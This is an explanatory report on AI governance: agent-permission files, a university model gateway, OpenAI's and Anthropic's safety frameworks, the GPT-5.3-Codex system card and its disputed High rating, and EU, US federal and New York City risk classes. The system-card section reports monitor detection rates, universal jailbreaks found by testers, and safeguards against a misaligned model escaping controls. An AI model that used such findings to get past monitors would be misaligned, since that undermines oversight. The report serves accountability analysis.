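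A later case in the same state involved a technical barrier rather than a request. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes the alleged scraping as bypassing SearchGuard, a Google system that restricts automated bulk access but lets ordinary users in. The court let Reddit's main DMCA claims proceed, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July. According to the legal blog internetcases, the court held that Reddit had plausibly alleged that SearchGuard was an effective access control.

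That decision, too, concerned only whether the claims could go forward. The law on scraping search results also remains unsettled. In the same month, Masnick (2026) reported in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that another judge had dismissed Google's own lawsuit over the scraping of its results but allowed it to refile.

### Permission files for web agents

AI agents do more on websites than crawlers do. They fill in forms, click buttons and make bookings, and robots.txt has no way to express rules about such actions. In January 2026 Marro and colleagues proposed a new file for this purpose, `agent-permissions.json`. One of their example rules looks like this:

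```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

One rule in the file allows an agent to click the "Post" button up to ten times an hour. Other rules can forbid an action or require a person to confirm it first. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, and links to interfaces that the site's operators would prefer agents to use.

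Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of the standard, for three reasons. Many sites, especially small ones, couldn't afford the infrastructure for it. A standard limited to permissions is easier to design and keep stable. Methods of detecting and blocking agents will also keep changing, and a separate standard won't need revising each time they do. A site can add its own enforcement to apply the rules in the file. The researchers hope that sites which now block all agents will instead block only those that break the published rules.

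Marro and colleagues also expect agent developers to comply because agents that follow the rules should face fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This incentive is weakest on the small sites that the first reason is meant to help, because a site that can't afford to detect rule-breaking can't reward agents for obeying. Such a site would have to rely on the makers of popular agent software to turn compliance on by default, as Marro and colleagues hope they will.

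An agent's software can enforce some of the rules. The researchers wrote a Python library that reads the file, and a developer can connect it to the software an agent uses to operate its browser. When the model tries to click a forbidden button, that software checks the file and blocks the click before it reaches the page. The guidelines in ordinary language reach the model only as instructions in its prompt, and a malicious site could use them to try to manipulate the agent.

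Software may ignore fields it doesn't recognise, as in Microsoft's Agent OS. If a future version of the format adds a modifier that limits a purchase button to certain hours, an older agent might read `"allowed": true`, ignore the modifier and buy something outside those hours.

### Model cards beside a gateway at Fontys

An organisation can enforce rules on the subjects that a model card covers if its users reach the model through software it controls. Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, tried this in a six-month pilot with 300 users. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a chat interface where students and staff choose a model, and a gateway that passes their requests to companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic.

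Fontys designed a card with twelve sections for the models it offers. The card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 records, among other things, that the model runs in the United States, that it costs more than the standard option and that undergraduates have to request access. Several of these subjects have a matching control:

| Subject in the card | Related control | What the control does |
|---|---|---|
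| Who may use the model | User groups in the university's directory | The gateway refuses users outside the approved groups |
| Hosting location | Routing settings and a consent box | The gateway uses European servers by default; for US-hosted models, users must first accept the location |
| Cost | Spending limits and a consent box | The gateway caps spending; users must first accept unusually high costs |
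| Limitations and undisclosed training data | Consent boxes | Users must acknowledge them before their first chat |
| Recommended uses, energy use and alternatives | None | These sections only inform users |

Staff set up these controls separately from the card. When a student asks for a restricted model, staff review the request and, if they approve it, add the student to a directory group. Huijts and Suilen describe no step in which the gateway reads the card, so changing a field in the card does not by itself change access. If someone edited the card to list the model as open to all undergraduates, the gateway would still refuse those outside the approved groups.

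The card can still affect access through the people who read it. Huijts and Suilen recommend that a committee or an "AI Officer" use each card when deciding whether to offer a model and to whom. The pilot didn't test this process. The technical team made these decisions informally, without documented criteria, and added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release.

The model card is separate from the gateway's controls, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the other. The sample card lists GPT-4o, a cheaper alternative, at 0.03–0.15 euros per million tokens in one section and 5–15 euros in another. The discrepancy could easily mislead a student comparing costs, but the gateway's spending limits don't depend on either figure.

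The consent boxes are a stronger control than a link to a document, because the chat interface blocks the conversation until the user has ticked every one, but ticking them doesn't show that the user understood them. It is also unclear whether the gateway checks for consent. Huijts and Suilen write that the chat interface stores consent locally, but also that the gateway refuses access without a record of it. If only the chat interface checks, users' own programs could call the gateway directly and send data to the United States without anyone having ticked a box. A tester could find out by sending the gateway a direct request from an account that has never given consent.

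Even a gateway doesn't enforce every apparent rule in a model card. The Claude card's section "When NOT to Use This Model" lists work with sensitive personal data, unless processing in the United States is acceptable. None of the controls that Huijts and Suilen describe checks what users type, so an approved user could paste in a list of patients and the gateway would pass it on.

Fontys can route requests involving sensitive data to models on its own hardware in the Netherlands. Users reach these models through the gateway too, so the university can control who has access and how much they use them. If one of them is open-weight, a student could download it from Hugging Face and run it on a laptop, where the university's controls wouldn't apply.

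## System cards and risk levels meant to trigger safeguards

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control than the publisher of an open-weight model, because it can refuse requests, close accounts and delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models this way, and both have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if they find them. Under OpenAI's framework, test results determine a risk level, such as "High", which should trigger safeguards.

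People in the company's release process, rather than a policy engine, act on a risk level like this. Staff review the test results, executives decide and engineers put safeguards in place. Outsiders rarely see that process, although OpenAI began a pilot with embedded outside evaluators in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most people have to rely on the framework and the system card.

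### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in version 2, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a risk level.
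2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group judges whether the model has reached the level, using the scores and any other evidence. It can ask for deeper tests first.
4. If the model has reached the level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards address it and how well they work.
5. The group recommends releasing the model, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.
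6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The required safeguards depend on the kind of ability:

| Ability | What "High" requires |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
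| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. In all three rows, the higher level, "Critical", requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had the levels "low" and "medium". OpenAI removed them because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", meaning that they made no difference to what its staff did.

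The remaining levels leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI lists possible safeguards only as examples, so "High" determines what kind of safeguard a model needs, but not which one or how good it must be. A commentary on version 2 of the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI can also relax the requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

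The chief executive has broader discretion, including the power to accept any risk that remains after the safeguards. The framework also allows leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster".

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Early editions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Version 3.4 (2026) uses these levels only for the protections on existing models. Anthropic found fixed lists "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about its system's risks.

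The policy still has thresholds for dangerous abilities. Next to each one, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Its own plans are, in short:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security measures |
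| The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| The model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Report on its abilities, its behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| The model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test the model's alignment, pursue ambitious security research and publish findings with outside review |

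Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It does promise to delay development in some circumstances. For example, if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

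Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models and their safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

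Anthropic can change a safeguard after describing it in a Risk Report. It promises either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. A safeguard described in March could be gone in May, and the public might not find out until the summer. But the policy requires Anthropic to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

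*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a fair defence of removing a label that nobody would enforce, but the vaguer promise will also give outsiders fewer clear violations to point to.

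Under Anthropic's old policy, outsiders could check some things exactly. In a 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The lapse was small, but the public learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex system card

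OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached that decision.

OpenAI ran three sets of tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. In the first, the model solved professional-level hacking puzzles about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In the second, it attacked web applications that had known types of weakness and succeeded 90% of the time, up from 87% for its predecessor. The third set had 15 simulated network scenarios, and a model passed a scenario if any of its 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8.

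The new model was the first to cross OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended network. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Like a policy engine that denies by default, this approach applies more protection when evidence is missing.

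The card then describes the safeguards. Some statements report a test, some only assert that a safeguard exists, and others state what OpenAI intends to do:

| What OpenAI states | Type | Support in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud agents run in isolated containers, with no network access by default | Assertion | A description, which customers can check for themselves |
| Training teaches the model not to undo users' edits | Test | A new evaluation of destructive actions |
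| A first filter recognises cybersecurity content | Test | It catches over 90% of such content |
| A second monitor recognises dangerous content | Test | On hard examples, it caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous responses |
| OpenAI tracks risk by account and can suspend users | Assertion | A description of the process, with no figures |
| Frequent users of high-risk functions must verify their identity | Assertion | A list of supported uses, with no test of the vetting |
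| Access controls and monitoring protect the model's weights | Assertion | A general description |
| OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of Codex | Assertion | The system's age and limitations, with no detection rate |
| OpenAI will fix the weaknesses that testers found | Intention | No deadline |
| OpenAI will clarify its framework | Intention | No date |

Readers who have only the card can't tell a well-tested safeguard from an untested one. An assertion may well be true, and a test may support it. The Safety Advisory Group saw an internal Safeguards Report with details that OpenAI left out of the card, partly because they could help attackers.

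The second monitor examines only what the first filter passes to it, so it can't catch anything the filter misses. It also raises many false alarms. In tests on the hard examples, only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more attacks, but acknowledges that the extra reviews could delay detecting real attackers.

OpenAI also hired testers to attack the monitor. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get forbidden answers to many different requests. They made 21 submissions, of which 6 worked on all six sample requests and 14 worked on at least four. In a second campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 cases.

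OpenAI concluded that bypassing the monitor takes a lot of effort and that, given its other safeguards, the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute seems to weaken the first conclusion. In about ten hours, its testers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries at each. An attacker who needed that many tries would give OpenAI many chances to notice. Even so, the time an average tester takes is a poor guide to how long a skilled one needs, and OpenAI itself observed that the more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster.

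These campaigns tested earlier models rather than the released system, and the monitor was set to block everything it classified as harmful or as high-risk "dual use", meaning help that could serve defenders or attackers. The card is unclear about whether an ordinary user's first high-risk request would go through after release. One passage describes the monitor as blocking high-risk dual-use content. In another, logged-in users have access to these capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only those who use them often must pass identity checks.

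The card gives the least evidence for the security of the model's weights, although the "High" level requires security controls in every category. It describes these controls in two short paragraphs and reports no test results. The text refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from 2025, which suggests that OpenAI copied the passage from an older card. The same controls may protect the new model, but the passage is weak evidence that anyone checked them for this release.

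### The dispute over the "High" level

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

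The complaint concerned safeguards against a misaligned model. The framework requires them for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability, and The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit.

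The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, appears in the framework's column describing risks, where it introduces the danger that a model could escape OpenAI's controls. The column of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a safeguard against a risk is needed only where the risk exists. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed and said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

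Autonomy matters on either reading, because showing that a model can't act autonomously is one way to satisfy the framework's requirement. If the requirement applied to every model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI needed either convincing evidence that this model lacked autonomy or another safeguard that met the standard. But if it applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could go ahead unless it had found that the model was autonomous.

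OpenAI didn't have strong evidence on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluation of this ability and used substitutes, such as a test of work in a computer terminal. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown the ability in these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. An outside company, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But a US government testing centre saw it make progress on difficult tasks for tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

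OpenAI applied its safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out High cybersecurity capability. It did not apply its misalignment safeguards, even though it couldn't measure long-range autonomy well. A policy that treated both uncertainties the same way would have required both sets of safeguards.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model after the fact, but acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a Safeguards Report on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is right, that admission is strong evidence that OpenAI had not met the requirement through monitoring.

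The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February 2026. OpenAI has not accepted that it broke the law, and the Midas Project's claim remains an allegation.

The level did change how OpenAI released the model. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the company was withholding full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and reserving the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. The "High" label therefore affected what customers could do, while its effect on internal use was in dispute. Auditors who checked only whether the label had triggered any safeguards would have missed the dispute over internal use.

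### When a risk judgement slowed development

In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

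The pause was also a response to a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, so it doesn't show what the risk level would have achieved alone. A narrower change, to monitoring, is better evidence. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capability, OpenAI extended mandatory monitoring, which had covered training and evaluations involving tools, to every use of Astra with tools. The extended rule applied to Astra because of this judgement about its risk.

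If the new monitoring detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. These details come from OpenAI itself, but an evaluator can check a specific rule with a time limit and a cost more easily than a general promise of "robust monitoring".

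OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the first model at that level and describes stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training had continued in August under the new security rules. Whether this training complied with the framework depends on when Astra became Critical and when the new rules counted as adequate, both of which OpenAI decides.

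Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework to codify it.

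Anthropic has also acted without first concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a more cautious response to uncertainty than OpenAI's treatment of autonomy in the same month, although publishing a report is easier for a company than delaying a model.

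In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a more costly step by announcing a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improved. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets the company pause even when no rule requires it. Outsiders can check a release pause much more easily than a filter or a security control, because customers can see whether a new model is available. But outsiders can't easily check whether the filters have improved enough to justify ending the pause.

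### Scoring disclosure in the AI Transparency Atlas

Researchers have so little access to release processes that they often study what companies disclose. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale. Safety evaluations count for 25 points, critical risks such as cyberattacks for 20, and training data for 15. The remaining 40 points cover subjects such as intended use and technical details.

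The software searches the web for documents on each subject, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the final label is set by majority vote. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to repeat the scoring often.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The subject that cost developers the most points was deceptive behaviour by models, with 148 points lost. Each model could earn 4 points for it, or 200 in total, so developers missed 74% of the available points. They missed 62% for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% for child safety.

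These gaps matter because outsiders can't examine a test that a company never describes. But a high score is not evidence that safeguards work. A developer can earn at most 4 points for describing its risk mitigations and 1 for its red-team results. Giving those subjects more weight wouldn't solve the problem, because the language models score how detailed a description is and don't test the safeguard. Reporting 132 failures makes OpenAI's card more detailed, but a card that reported a flawless monitor in equal detail could earn the same points.

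Mamirov and colleagues set out to measure how complete documentation is, and their method suits that purpose. But it can't detect a change to a safeguard unless the documents also change. If a company switched off its misuse monitor the day after publishing a system card, its score would stay the same. A company would also get no credit for an excellent monitor it had never described.

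## Risk classes in law and public registers

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model is "High" and what to do about it. A legislature can take over both decisions by defining a risk class in law and attaching duties to it, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not taken effect yet. New York City's rules on hiring software have applied since 2023, but state auditors found that the city was enforcing them poorly.

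### The EU's classes and who assigns them

The EU AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them in their work. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission sorts systems into four classes:

| Class | Example | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Detecting employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned |
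| High risk | Screening job applicants | Detailed duties for providers and deployers |
| Transparency risk, often called "limited" | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | No duties |

When the Commission prepared the law, it estimated that 85% of systems would have no duties.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment (Annex I). Or it may have a use that the Act lists under one of eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III).

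The provider makes the initial classification before the system goes on the market. The Commission's draft guidelines tie the class to the system's intended purpose, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that human involvement doesn't affect it. Human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk class, so a provider can't avoid the class by adding a human reviewer.

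*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to common types of AI agent. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A customer service agent, which may have almost the same software, normally has only transparency duties under the Act, but it becomes high-risk if a company uses it in credit decisions.

An AI system's legal risk class doesn't depend on what a configuration file contains. If a recruitment company changes `riskLevel` from "high" to "limited" in its agent's profile, the company's legal duties stay the same. The edit could still mislead a customer or regulator who relied on the profile.

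### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can avoid the high-risk class for a system with a use listed in Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm. Under Article 6(3), the system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
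- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

In hiring, the exemption might cover software that transcribes interviews or formats documents. According to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, the exemption will probably not cover a system that ranks candidates or influences their scores. A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

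The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk class. It must write down its reasons and show them to national authorities on request. As with the read-only hint in MCP, the cautious classification applies by default, and the party making the claim benefits from removing it. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption skips the safeguards, whereas the opposite mistake creates unnecessary work.

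Providers that claim the exemption must also register their systems in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement. *AI Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objected in a joint letter. The final law kept registration but shortened the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds. A journalist could find out from the database that a company considers its hiring tool a "narrow procedural task", but would have to ask the company for its reasons.

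### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they moved the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

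The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These include the requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight, and the deployer's duty to assign competent people to that oversight. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is also postponed, except for a paragraph about guidelines. A company that labels its agent "high-risk under the EU AI Act" in December 2026 is therefore predicting how a future rule will apply.

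Other parts of the Act do apply now:

| Rule | Start date | Depends on the high-risk class? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025; December 2026 for sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material | No |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, revised in July 2026 | No |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2026; December 2026 for machine-readable marks from older generative systems | No |
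| Risk management, logging and human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
| Registration in the EU database | Unclear | Yes, or on a claim to the exemption |

A "high-risk" label currently adds nothing to an operator's duties under the AI Act, except possibly registration, which remains unresolved. A company using an agent to screen applicants must follow data protection and discrimination law, along with the rules in the first three rows where they apply, whether the agent is labelled "limited" or "high". Changing the label of the sample a2p agent at the start from "limited" to "high" would therefore remove no legal duty and add almost none at present.

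Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the new requirements even after the deadline. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market if at least one unit was on the market before that date. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches the same kind of tool in January 2028 must meet all of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. For other systems, much depends on which updates count as significant, because AI developers often replace the model inside a product.

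A company can attach its own consequences to an AI system's risk class, whatever the law currently requires. Patrick (2026), who maintains the Arsia Protocol for AI agents, told a W3C mailing list that the protocol puts the EU risk class in each agent's signed identity record. By Patrick's account, it rejects agents classed as "unacceptable-risk" and admits high-risk agents only if they present a compliance profile. If the software works as described, changing an agent's label can change whether the protocol admits it. The signature can show who issued the label and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the class is correct.

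### A duty to register without a finished register

The EU database is meant to show the public which high-risk systems are on the market. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 71*, most entries will be public and machine-readable, and the database will include systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption.

The Commission now expects to open the register in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. Henning adds that the Omnibus did not postpone the separate article that requires registration, which could mean that companies have had to register since 2 August 2026. A good argument against that reading is that the duty applies to systems that Article 6 classifies or exempts, and Article 6 doesn't apply yet.

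The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* page states that providers "are obliged to register their systems in this database", but gives no start date. The page is marked "POC", usually short for "proof of concept". A company that relied on this statement could spend time trying to register in an unfinished database to meet a duty that may not exist yet.

### Advance notice

Companies can tell from a system's legal risk class what duties are coming, even if none apply yet. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises providers and deployers to keep preparing despite the delay. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* recommends using the delay to assess high-risk systems and fix weaknesses in how companies manage them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists classification, talks with suppliers, documentation, testing and budgeting as work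 to start well in advance.

The advice is sound, although law firms sell this kind of help. A company can't add reliable logging to a complicated system in a week, and it may need new contracts before its suppliers will share test results. A `risk_class: high` label in an internal inventory can help a manager decide which systems need money and staff first.

Advance notice of a duty is a weaker incentive than a duty already in force, however, and the Omnibus weakened it further. A company can avoid most of the cost by launching before the deadline and not changing the design afterwards. Companies that were ready for August 2026 paid for their preparations 16 months before they had to, and those that waited may reasonably hope for another delay. Advance notice also does not protect applicants whom an unsupervised system rejects before the duty applies.

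### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US government has a class, "high-impact" AI, whose duties are already in force for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, created it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The class replaced two from the Biden administration, one for AI that affected rights and one for AI that affected safety.

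Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train the people who oversee it and offer affected people a remedy or an appeal. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that an agency must pause or stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. If agencies obey this last requirement, reclassifying a system from ordinary to high-impact can determine whether it keeps running.

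Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance. An agency can waive a requirement for a particular system, but according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly. A public waiver is much better than an undisclosed one because readers can see which safeguard is missing and ask why.

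*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline. Some had met the requirements, but a handful were still working on them. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice had fallen behind agencies that had posted updated inventories of their AI uses and explained the changes. Both departments make decisions that can deprive people of their liberty, so their inventories matter more than most.

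Unfinished paperwork doesn't prove that an agency broke the rule, since the agency might have paused the system or granted a waiver rather than carried on as before. An up-to-date inventory should help the public tell these cases apart, so late posting is itself a problem. But even a complete inventory depends on how each agency classifies its own systems. If an agency decides that a tool is not a "principal basis" for its decisions, the minimum practices don't apply to it.

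### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 offers better evidence of what happens when organisations classify themselves, because both researchers and auditors have checked compliance. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

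The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups by sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

```
impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group
```

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool. A low ratio might help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim under other laws.

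In an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). An employer with no audit on its website hasn't necessarily broken the law. It might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition because a person makes the final choice. The researchers called this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no duty or is ignoring one.

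In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

The comparison is strong evidence of weak enforcement because it tests the enforcer directly and the gap is so large, though the sample was small and a potential violation may have an innocent explanation. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the reviews.

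More basically, the department had trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. Employers that posted nothing were harder to catch than those that posted a flawed audit, which the city could examine.

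According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. More careful reviews of published audits should help, but the department will also need a way to find employers that publish none, such as asking the companies that sell hiring tools for their customer lists.

New York City's register of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that another state audit found the city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may be progress, but the number listed doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

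### Safety frameworks that a state can enforce

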